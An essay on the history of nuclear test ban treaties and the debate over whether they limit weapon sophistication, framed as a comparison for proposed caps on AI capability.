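# Nuclear test bans as limits on weapon sophistication, and what they suggest for capping AI capability

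## The test ban treaties and the weapons knowledge that had already spread

Nuclear test bans are agreements in which states give up some or all nuclear explosions. Governments have concluded four: the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) of 1974, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which has not entered into force. Before they stopped testing, the United States conducted 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

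In April 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on test explosions while the powers negotiated about production and stockpiles. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb by then, so every serious negotiation over a test ban has started after the first weapons existed. People have long argued about what a ban can still restrain at that point.

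### Limits on numbers and limits on quality

Most arms control treaties limit the number of weapons a state may have. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, capped long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads they carried. Such a cap lets each side replace old warheads with better ones. A test ban lets a state build as many copies as it likes of a design it has already proved, but makes it harder to develop a new one. This second approach, limiting how advanced weapons may become rather than how many a state may have, is usually called qualitative arms control.

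Both superpowers openly acknowledged in 1963 that their treaty did not limit the number of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told senators that it would neither halt production nor reduce existing stockpiles. The Soviet government said the same in reply to Chinese criticism. A senator read the Soviet statement into the ratification debate, and in the extract in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government reserves the right to test underground and enlarge its arsenal.

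"More advanced" has a fairly definite meaning for nuclear weapons. The simplest kind is the gun-type fission weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Fission weapons get their energy from splitting uranium or plutonium atoms. An implosion weapon also uses fission, but it compresses the nuclear material, usually plutonium, with conventional explosives. A boosted weapon uses a small amount of fusion to make the fission more efficient. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion drives a second, much larger fusion stage.

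The steps differ in yield, the energy of the explosion, measured in tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons (thousand tons), while the American thermonuclear test of March 1954 yielded about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much.

They also took different amounts of testing. The physicist Zia Mian, in *A step toward what?*, points out that the United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one before. (Kennedy told the Senate that the Hiroshima bomb had taken one test, but the July 1945 test was of the implosion design later used on Nagasaki.) Mian concludes that a nuclear-armed world could have come about without any tests, though probably without thermonuclear weapons.

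### What had already spread by the mid-1960s

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949. It was an implosion weapon that drew partly on documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. But Mian cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that without implosion the Soviet physicists would still have had a gun-type uranium bomb by 1951. Britain tested in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953.

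Five states had tested by the end of 1964, and officials in Washington expected more to follow. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American papers, describes China and Israel as on the verge of a nuclear weapons capability at the start of the 1960s. In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

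The best evidence of how far design knowledge had spread is an experiment run from May 1964 to April 1967 by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, an American weapon design laboratory. It asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from public information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) explains that the laboratory wanted to know whether capable people with no background in weapons could do it. The experiment's name came from intelligence analysts, who had worried in the 1950s about which state would be the "4th country" with the bomb and, once France had tested one, about an indefinite Nth.

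The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the papers with government redactions. Livermore began with two new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular post at the laboratory in 1966. They were asked to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that, in small numbers, would give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. They could use unclassified technical help, the laboratory's computers and the open literature, which by then covered explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors extensively, but they could not use anything classified. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's reactions would give them hints.

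The team chose an implosion design over a gun-type because it promised more efficiency and more room for later development, and because it was the more interesting problem. They said they could have finished a gun-type much sooner, and two reviewers reasonably remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. By the end of 1966, after about three man-years of work, the team had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. After their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that it would have exploded with a force on the order of the Hiroshima bomb's.

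They judged their design "credible without a test", but wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing." This comparison is the most useful part of their report for the history of test bans.

There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. Frank did not think that any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Reviewers also cut the report's conclusions on whether the design was practicable, so public accounts of its success rely on officials' summaries and what the participants later told journalists. Nobody built the weapon, and the main expense in the experiment's cost estimate was making plutonium, which required a plant costing about $60 million and some $10 million a year to run. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the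 Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that a design on paper is a long way from producing the nuclear material, machining the parts and surviving the work. By the mid-1960s, then, any state with good physicists could acquire the knowledge for a basic fission weapon. The material was much harder to get, and a test ban does not limit access to it.

### The four treaties

| Treaty | What it forbids | Who joined | Signature | Entry into force |
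|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border | United States, Soviet Union and Britain first; 124 states by 2003; France and China never signed | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | United States and Soviet Union | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 |
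| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Explosions outside weapon test sites above 150 kilotons singly, or 1,500 kilotons in a group | United States and Soviet Union | 28 May 1976 | 11 December 1990 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions, everywhere | 183 signatories by August 2016, without India, Pakistan and North Korea | Opened 24 September 1996 | Not in force |

The 1963 treaty was a fallback from a ban on all tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating in Geneva in October 1958. For almost three years after the talks began, none of them tested. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a 1985 survey, traces the failure to agree on a full ban mainly to underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases.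 By 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year and the Soviets had offered three, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose five. In July the two sides dropped underground tests from the agenda and finished a treaty in ten days. It banned tests only in the three environments that each side could monitor with its own equipment, and any party could leave on three months' notice.

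By 1974 the positions had partly reversed. Moscow pressed for a complete ban, and Washington resisted over verification and the reliability of its existing warheads. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls that five weeks of talks in Moscow produced a compromise that allowed underground testing below a ceiling. The Americans expected a figure between 100 and 200 kilotons, and the leaders settled on 150 at their summit. That was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which left a great deal of room for testing. A ceiling on yield also limits sophistication only indirectly, since a new design can have a small yield. Because testers could not predict yields exactly, the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight accidental breaches a year. Ratification then stalled over verification, but from 1976 both governments said they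 would keep to the limit anyway.

The companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. Both countries had carried out such explosions, the Soviet Union 124 times, and negotiators could find no way to be sure that weapon designers had learned nothing from a "peaceful" explosion. They therefore classified explosions by location, counting any inside a declared weapon test site as a weapon test and any elsewhere as peaceful.

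The complete ban came only after the Cold War. Its first article commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). During the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted exceptions for very small tests. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that France asked for a threshold of 100 to 300 tons and the United States for one of four pounds, and that the five recognised nuclear states settled on zero because they could not agree on any other figure. India blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, which has never happened.

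### What governments wanted in 1963

In 1963, freezing weapon design was one of several aims of the test ban, and for the public it was hardly the main one.

The history that accompanies the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* (LTBT) dates the alarm over fallout to a test in March 1954, which had almost twice the expected yield and contaminated a far larger area than planners had allowed for. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test later fell on Japan. The American Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied any harm while its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Burr and Montford mention a tentative government estimate from 2001 that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The LTBT's preamble therefore names an end to radioactive contamination as a purpose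 in its own right. France and China kept testing in the air for years, but the three original parties stopped.

Leaders also wanted to ease tension, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy (1963) gave this reason in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, alongside fallout, national security and the spread of weapons to new states. Burr and Montford count the spread of weapons among Kennedy's central motives, with China the chief worry. American officials even considered joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not take up the idea. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a treaty allowing underground tests could stop a determined newcomer, but they thought it "worth a try". China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed.

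The argument that a ban would slow new weapon designs applied mostly to the complete ban that negotiators had failed to get. Officials believed that testing advanced design quickly. Robert McNamara, in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*, observed that three years had in the past been enough for one or even two new generations of weapons. John McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, expected an effective ban to "freeze the present status of nuclear weapons" apart from modest laboratory refinements and whatever a cheat could learn from tests too small to detect. He disliked the prospect because a freeze would preserve the Soviet lead in very large warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) reported that supporters hoped a ban would lock in American superiority, but rejected that view because they expected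 the Soviets to test in secret. Both McCone and the Chiefs assumed that a state which kept to a full ban would forgo new weapons, but they disagreed with the supporters about who would gain from that.

Little of this survived in the treaty the powers signed. Kennedy assured the Senate that it "does not halt American nuclear progress" and promised an active development programme with underground tests. The Chiefs gave their support only after the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing. The design motive remained only in Kennedy's argument that other powers could develop all kinds of weapons more cheaply and quickly by testing in the atmosphere than underground.

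### The preamble of 1996 and the American reading of it

The CTBT gave the aim of limiting weapon design more prominence than earlier treaties had, but in its preamble and not in its obligations. The preamble, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), says that a halt to all nuclear explosions will constrain efforts to develop and improve nuclear weapons, while "ending the development of advanced new types". This wording was a compromise. According to the Acronym Institute, thirteen states, including Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, had proposed saying that the treaty "should end the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". The nuclear powers accepted that a ban would constrain modernisation but resisted making it an instrument of disarmament, so the final text used "ending" only for advanced new types.

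The United States then set out its own interpretation in an official commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, which reads the paragraph as a forecast of the treaty's effects. On this reading, the language "does not imply that the Treaty prohibits the development of new types" of weapon or the improvement of old ones, only that a halt to explosions will hold back such work.

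Critics with very different politics have objected to the gap between the two. Mian, who would prefer a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, takes the American reading as a sign that the nuclear states mean to go on developing weapons without tests. Baker Spring (2012), in *CTBT*, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reads the same paragraph as a plan for "nuclear disarmament by atrophy" and argues that it rules out any serious effort to maintain the American arsenal. Spring gives the preamble too much weight. The binding article forbids only explosions, and Lawrence Scheinman, a specialist in non-proliferation, notes that computer simulation and other non-nuclear work on warheads remain legal. The American commentary is therefore right about the law. But this means the treaty restrains design only where designers need an explosion to trust their work, and how often they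 do is an engineering question.

### Why the comparison with AI arises

Some proposals for an AI treaty would set a capability cap, an agreed limit on how capable new AI models may become. Governments that adopted a cap now would be in something like the position of the test ban negotiators in 1963, because the basic capability has already spread. Developers have released many capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. The public floor is the level of AI capability that anyone can obtain from these models, whatever rules governments later impose on the leading companies. Governments can still hope to limit how far anyone goes beyond that floor.

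## Three assessments of what test bans achieved

In 1963 American officials argued over who would gain from a full test ban, but supporters and opponents mostly assumed that it would slow the design of new weapons. Later writers also disagree about whether test bans have that effect. The constraint view is that ending tests kept weapons about as sophisticated as those states had already tested. The substitution view is that states kept developing weapons by means that don't require tests. The unequal-burden view is that a ban restrains scrupulous states and lets others cheat.

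### The constraint view

In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997), the physicist Richard Garwin, who had worked on American nuclear weapons since 1950, makes the technical case that a ban limits design. He grants that the CTBT leaves a state free to work on new weapons, but argues that the work will not get far. Governments want to be sure that a nuclear weapon will explode as intended, and they would be less sure of a new design than of the tested ones they already have. He concludes that untested designs are "poor substitutes for existing types" and that a government under a ban will probably keep to maintaining and remaking the weapons it has. When the two countries still tested, the United States typically used six explosions to develop a new model, and France reportedly used about 22.

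A state can be less sure of an untested weapon the more it differs from those the state has already exploded. Garwin thought that, without testing, a nuclear-armed state could design and even build new weapons within its existing experience, though without full confidence in them. It would not have much confidence in a new thermonuclear design. It could not develop a radically new device, such as the X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion that American laboratories worked on in the 1980s. A state starting from nothing could build a gun-type weapon with reasonable confidence and an early implosion weapon with somewhat less. It would be less sure of a boosted weapon, and would have very little confidence in an untested thermonuclear one. The young physicists at Livermore had judged the limits to be much the same thirty years earlier.

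Garwin argued that computers and laboratory experiments do little to get round this, because "computation does not make a weapon work that would not otherwise have functioned". He concluded that designers using the tools for checking old warheads could not go far towards substantially new ones with high confidence. The United States had the best tools but little reason to replace weapons that already worked, and other states would find the task harder.

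The argument also depends on old weapons staying reliable without tests, since otherwise governments would soon abandon the ban. Garwin points out that most maintenance never involved explosions. American laboratories took apart eleven weapons of each type every year, which gave them about a 70 per cent chance of catching a flaw present in one weapon in ten. They could test most of the roughly 4,000 parts separately and remake those that aged. He expected this to work for at least several decades, as long as the laboratories did not tinker with the parts they could not test. So far he has been right. The United States last tested in 1992, and Kimball (2025) reports in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the heads of its weapons laboratories still consider explosive tests unnecessary for a reliable arsenal.

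Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty. He writes that the taboo on testing "impedes the development of new and more advanced nuclear warhead designs" and so helps to prevent a dangerous competition. He bases this on the claim, in *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* (2025), that more than 2,000 test explosions between 1945 and 2017 fuelled the development of deadlier weapons. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security policy group, also credits the treaty with constraining new warhead types.

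New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, giving supporters of the test ban a further reason to value it. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*, published after the expiry, contrasts the lost limit on the quantity of weapons with the remaining limit on their quality. Because the CTBT is still not in force, the remaining limit is mostly a moratorium, a voluntary halt that a state can end at will. The Stimson Center also admits that the treaty permits "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a nuclear explosion, and that monitors may miss very small or well-hidden tests. These recent writers give good reasons to care about a limit on quality, but Garwin's argument is still the one to examine for evidence that the limit works.

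That argument depends on governments demanding near-certainty that their weapons will work. Garwin doubted that "real organizations of real people" would put much trust in a stockpile of untested implosion weapons. His view is plausible for a superpower with thousands of proven warheads, but a test ban would constrain a government less if it could accept more doubt, or a heavier and less efficient weapon.

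### The substitution view

The disarmament advocate Zia Mian and the conservative Christopher Ford have opposite politics, but both have argued that a test ban leaves weapons development largely intact. Ford was the American special representative for nuclear non-proliferation before joining the Hudson Institute, a research institute in Washington.

Mian argues that a nuclear-armed world could have arisen without tests. He cites South Africa, which completed six gun-type bombs between 1979 and 1989 and never exploded one. The National Academies found in 2002 that better computers and instruments had since extended the range of untested weapons that a state could trust. Mian thinks that, in practice, tests let some states arm themselves faster and with lighter weapons, and perhaps gave them more confidence that the weapons would work.

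Thermonuclear weapons needed a lot of testing, but Mian treats the decision to develop them as a political choice. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer told the American government that a hydrogen bomb was probably feasible but might take many tests. No member was willing to endorse building it. Mian argues that if the government had listened, it would have removed a major reason for the decades of testing that followed.

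Mian finally considers what states intend now. A law that President Obama signed in November 2015 commits the United States to keep exercising every skill needed to design, produce and deploy nuclear weapons, and to plan for certifying them without explosions. Mian finds similar ambitions in Russia, Britain and France, and in Pakistan, which has tested on only two days. He concludes that the treaty's entry into force "might not significantly constrain nuclear-weapons development for any state".

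Only this last step really conflicts with Garwin, who also thought that a newcomer could build a simple bomb without testing but could hardly build a thermonuclear one. Mian's evidence shows that governments expect to go on developing weapons. To show that a ban does not constrain them, he would also need to show how far the new weapons depart from designs already tested.

Ford addresses that problem more directly in *Test Ban Treaty, Take Two* (The New Atlantis, 2009). He thinks supporters and critics of the CTBT both wrongly assume that weapons development requires tests. A state with past test data and powerful computers might continue development without them if it accepted lower standards than American planners set during the Cold War. Even a newcomer could do reasonably effective work if it settled for modest sophistication and used somewhat more nuclear material in each weapon. Ford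 suggests that the gun-type, the oldest design, might suit a modern task such as attacking deeply buried bunkers.

A state can also reuse a tested design. The United States planned to do this with its Reliable Replacement Warhead, which designers adapted from an older tested design so that it would not need a new explosive test. Congress cut the funding in 2008, and President Obama cancelled the project the next year. A state can also get a tested design from abroad. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a smuggling network, supplied Libya with a tested Chinese design.

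Ford infers from these cases that a ban "could simply push competition toward design approaches that do not require testing". He does not say this would be worse than having no limits. He wants American senators to ask whose plans a ban would inhibit most and what kinds of competition it would favour.

Mian thinks that the test ban does little to stop the nuclear powers, so he would instead put diplomatic effort into a treaty that prohibits the weapons themselves. He also thinks that reducing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and ending their production, would restrain states more than a test ban does. He was writing as the United Nations moved towards negotiating a prohibition. In October 2016 its disarmament committee voted for talks by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions.

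Ford and Garwin both accept that a state can trust a new design without testing it if it is close enough to ones the state has already exploded. Garwin focuses on the designs that would need a test, while Ford stresses how much a state can do without one, especially if it does not insist on the lightest and most efficient warhead. They could both be right about the engineering and still disagree about whether the ban matters, because that depends on how much military value the designs that need testing would have added.

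### The unequal-burden view

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a full ban in 1963 because they expected the Soviet Union to test in secret. Critics in the 1990s shared this fear and also worried that American warheads would decay. President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997, where approval needed a two-thirds majority. The debate opened on 8 October 1999, and within a week senators rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one voting present.

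Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, opened for the opponents (Congressional Record, 8 October 1999). He relied on a letter from six former secretaries of defence, who predicted that confidence in the American stockpile "would inevitably decline" without tests. Kyl explained that American warheads were the most sophisticated in the world, with thousands of parts and an expected life of about 20 years. In the past, the laboratories had replaced old designs with new ones before age became a problem. Under a ban, they would have to remake old parts, sometimes with new materials and incomplete records, and could not check the result by exploding it.

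By Kyl's figures, about a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed tests to resolve faults that appeared after deployment, and in three-quarters of those cases only the continuing test programme had revealed the fault. The government planned to replace testing with stockpile stewardship, which means keeping warheads reliable by inspection, laboratory experiment and computation. Kyl supported the programme but noted that its planners did not expect to have all the necessary capabilities until 2010. He also complained that a ban would stop safety improvements when only one of the nine warhead types had all six available safety features.

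On this argument, the burden would fall unequally because cruder weapons need less testing. Kyl quoted CIA director George Tenet, who had told the Senate in 1997 that testing "becomes critical only when a program moves beyond basic designs". A new nuclear state could therefore build a weapon like the Hiroshima bomb without breaking the ban. An established rival could test secretly at low yields, which Kyl said monitors could not reliably detect.

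The Heritage Foundation made the same case in print two days before the debate. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, Spring (1999) calls American warheads "far more dependent on a rigorous testing program" than the crude weapons that poorer states might want. He adds that the number of American warhead types would fall from 30 in 1985 to nine in 2000, so a fault in one type could sideline a large part of the arsenal. He also argues that new missiles would have to fit old warheads, and that if Russia or China cheated, either could veto any response in the UN Security Council. He concludes that the United States would eventually have no nuclear deterrent.

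Clinton had promised to leave the treaty and resume testing if officials could not certify a vital warhead as safe and reliable. Spring did not believe any president would do so. His main evidence was that the United States had stayed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, despite Soviet violations and then the collapse of the Soviet Union. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty three years after Spring's assessment.

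Supporters answered that the ban would favor the United States, not its rivals. Joseph Biden, then a Democratic senator, mocked the idea that an untested Hiroshima-type bomb would transform a rival's position while 6,000 sophisticated American warheads would fail to deter anyone. Even if 3,000 of them failed, he said, another 3,000 would remain. His list of supporters, printed in the Congressional Record, included 32 Nobel laureates in physics, five current or former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs and the directors of all three weapons laboratories. Some of Kyl's strongest quotations about gaps in scientific understanding had come from one of those directors, Paul Robinson of Sandia.

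Clinton said that India and Pakistan might complain of a big American advantage under a test ban, because the United States was spending $4.5 billion on maintaining its stockpile (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). A similar argument has returned since 2025. In *Experts*, a report for *Defense News*, Losey (2025) found that specialists agreed other nations would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up. The Stimson Center names China and North Korea as most likely to gain, because they have less test data.

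The Senate's vote is weak evidence about who had the better technical argument. In the Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October, Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, complained that the treaty had received only a couple of days on the Senate floor, while the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. He was disputing an earlier remark by Trent Lott, the Republican leader, that the debate would last 15 or 16 hours and that most treaties got less. A procedural vote that day, which Daschle called a vote to kill the treaty, split exactly on party lines, 55 to 45. But some opposition went beyond party tactics. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October, a two-thirds majority was inconceivable once Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, had opposed the treaty on national security grounds.

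Bailey and Scheber (2011) gave the fullest later version of the case when President Obama proposed to try again. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which they wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research institute in Virginia, compares the United States and Russia, which both claimed to have stopped testing. The United States had certified no new warhead design since 1992, while Russia had modernised its warheads and, according to press reports and Russian officials, added new types. Bailey and Scheber therefore accept that halting tests had helped to stop the improvement of American weapons, and argue that a permanent ban would "freeze the qualitative aspects of U.S. nuclear weapons" while rivals went on improving theirs.

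Bailey and Scheber give several reasons why rivals might escape the freeze. The CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to forbid any nuclear yield at all. Treaty supporters say Russia agreed to this in the negotiations, but Bailey and Scheber object that no public document records the agreement. They say Russia apparently conducts very small tests. Rivals might also hide somewhat larger tests, or prefer designs that need less testing. They argue that even low-yield tests would train a new generation of Russian designers, while American designers could learn only from calculations.

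The comparison between the two countries is suggestive, but they differed in more than their attitude to tests. By Bailey and Scheber's own figures, Russia assigned 25 per cent of its defence budget to upgrading nuclear forces in 2009, while the American share for strategic nuclear forces was about 4 per cent at most, even including the weapons laboratories' budget. They also acknowledge that American policy restricted new warheads separately from the halt in testing. The Reliable Replacement Warhead needed no test but was dropped for lack of money. Bailey and Scheber say that Russia probably either based its new warheads on designs it had already tested or tested in secret. The treaty does not forbid basing new warheads on tested designs, so the United States could have done the same.

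The gloomiest forecast of 1999 has not come true either. Spring expected the American deterrent to deteriorate without tests, and after 34 years without one the arsenal is still in service. The claim that a ban harms the United States more than Russia or China is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on American weapons failing. Ford did not share the critics' belief that development requires tests, but thought they might be right about ageing. American designers had fitted the greatest performance into the smallest warheads, and states with simpler warheads might have less trouble keeping them reliable.

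### Where the views part

The critics agree with Garwin more than either side usually admits. Spring cites the Los Alamos director's statement that he would not certify a new design of the type in the American stockpile without testing it. This is Garwin's main premise, but Spring treats it as a reason to reject the treaty. Much therefore depends on which weapons need a test. Kyl and Garwin also directly disagree about hydronuclear tests, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive would. Kyl said that these tests help states develop new weapon concepts, while Garwin wrote that they have no value for new designs.

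The warheads that states have built since they stopped testing should help decide between these views. If Garwin is right, new warheads should stay close to designs that somebody has exploded. Ford would expect that too, but also that these warheads would meet new military needs well enough that governments seldom feel held back by the lack of tests. If Bailey and Scheber are right, Russia and China should have moved further from their old designs than the United States has.

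Secret testing supports the unequal-burden view only if a test can be small enough to hide and still large enough to be useful. Bailey and Scheber quote Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, who believed that designers could adequately test most designs at one to ten kilotons. Kyl said that the treaty's monitoring network could detect explosions above one kiloton when nobody tried to conceal them. Cheats would therefore have to hide tests of a kiloton or more, or learn something important from smaller ones.

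The views also differ on how firmly a ban binds a powerful state that wants to leave. In a foreword to Bailey and Scheber's study, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, and the strategist Keith Payne argue that the United States probably would not have left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as quickly without the attacks of September 2001. They feared that a ratified test ban would be just as hard to leave. Supporters of a ban now worry that the testing moratorium is too weak. President Trump suggested in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume, and that Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. Garwin wrote in 1997 that no nuclear power could keep testing without provoking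 the others to test too.

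## Which kinds of nuclear weapon need a test explosion

Supporters and critics of test bans largely agree that a state can build a simple nuclear weapon without testing it but would struggle to build an advanced one that way. What a ban achieves therefore depends on which weapons a state can build without testing, and this varies between states. The most careful public assessments come from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) appeared three years after the Senate rejected the treaty, and the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) updated it. Both reports assessed what a state could do without any tests and what it could gain by cheating with small ones. Their conclusions are expert judgements, because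 only a test explosion can show for certain whether a weapon works.

### Weapons a state can trust untested

The designers of the untested gun-type bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had little doubt that it would work. In June 1945, scientists on the American bomb project, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the new weapon to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. The gun-type was the only bomb available then, and Mian points out that the scientists expressed no worry in their report that it might fail. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any nation with modest technical competence could now build such a weapon using laboratory measurements and non-nuclear trials.

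South Africa built its small arsenal this way. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, counts five usable weapons, one device fit only for an underground demonstration, and an unfinished seventh. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the 1993 international inspection team with clearance to examine the designs. He explains that South Africa chose the gun-type design partly because experts widely agreed it needed no nuclear test. The government wanted to be able to deny having a bomb, and an implosion weapon would have required a test that revealed it.

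South Africa did prepare for a test. In 1977 it had shafts ready in the Kalahari Desert and planned a rehearsal with a device that contained no weapon-grade uranium, then a real explosion in 1978, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. A Soviet satellite discovered the site on 30 July 1977, and South Africa called off the test. Officials later described a strategy in which a test was mainly a political signal. South Africa would first leave other states in doubt about whether it had the bomb, then tell Washington, and explode a device underground only as a last step.

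The lack of a nuclear test did not cause the programme's worst technical problem either. In about 1982, an exercise with a dummy weapon exposed a serious safety defect in the mechanical design. South Africa completed no more devices until 1988, but its engineers fixed the defect without a nuclear explosion.

South Africa is weaker evidence about more advanced weapons. Its nuclear scientists had hoped to develop boosted and thermonuclear designs, as the great powers had, but never got past the gun-type. However, no treaty barred them from testing underground in the 1980s. Kelley blames the lack of progress on poor communication, vague goals and the different cultures of the scientists, the engineers and the military. The government had also decided by 1985 to stop at seven devices.

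Implosion weapons are harder to get right, but experts have become more willing to believe that a state could trust an untested one. Garwin doubted this in 1997. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences thought that a skilled state could reproduce the Nagasaki bomb "with some confidence" without a full test, and could attempt a much lighter weapon, comparable to the American Mark 7 bomb of 1951, with somewhat less confidence. Mian notes that the United States had carried out fourteen post-war tests before the series in which it tested the Mark 7. The National Research Council was more definite in 2012, concluding in Finding 4-10 that even a country with modest industry that had never tested "could confidently build and deploy" a simple fission weapon, with one stage and no boosting, if it had enough nuclear material.

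States that armed themselves quietly provide some evidence for this. In 1997 Garwin listed Israel and Pakistan as countries believed to have untested nuclear weapons, or components ready to assemble into them. Mian reports that Pakistan's air force had decided by 1995 that an untested implosion bomb was fit to drop from an F-16 fighter. Pakistan did not hold its first test until 1998. However, it had received a lot of help from China, so its confidence did not rest on its own work alone.

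A new nuclear state that stops at this level has early fission weapons, which are heavy and use a great deal of uranium or plutonium for the energy they release. The National Academy of Sciences judged that such a state could not use the material much more efficiently without tests. A limit on the quality of its weapons therefore also limits how many it can build from the same stock of material. The weapons may also be too large for its missiles, although a ship or a large aircraft could carry them.

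### What tests of different sizes would teach

A National Research Council committee drew up a table of what experienced nuclear states and newcomers could achieve with tests of increasing yield. The committee wanted to know how much a state could gain by cheating on a test ban, but the table also indicates what a state gives up by complying. A state that can test at one yield can also do everything listed for lower yields, and experienced states can do everything newcomers can.

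| Yield of the test | What a state with little test experience could gain | What a state with much test experience could also gain |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiments, which the CTBT allows | Simple, bulky fission weapons such as the gun-type | Limited insight into boosted designs |
| Below 1 ton | Practice and confidence in weapons physics | Checks on safety in accidents; confirmation of some unboosted designs |
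| 1 to 100 tons | Checks on safety in accidents; work on unboosted designs | Some unboosted weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Work on improved implosion designs; confidence in some small weapons | Proof of compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton; confirmation of some untested implosion designs |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | A start on low-yield boosted weapons and, eventually, some low-yield thermonuclear ones | Low-yield boosted weapons and some low-yield thermonuclear ones, fully tested |
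| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New kinds of boosted and thermonuclear weapons; advanced strategic concepts |

The safety checks in the table establish whether a warhead would produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off by accident.

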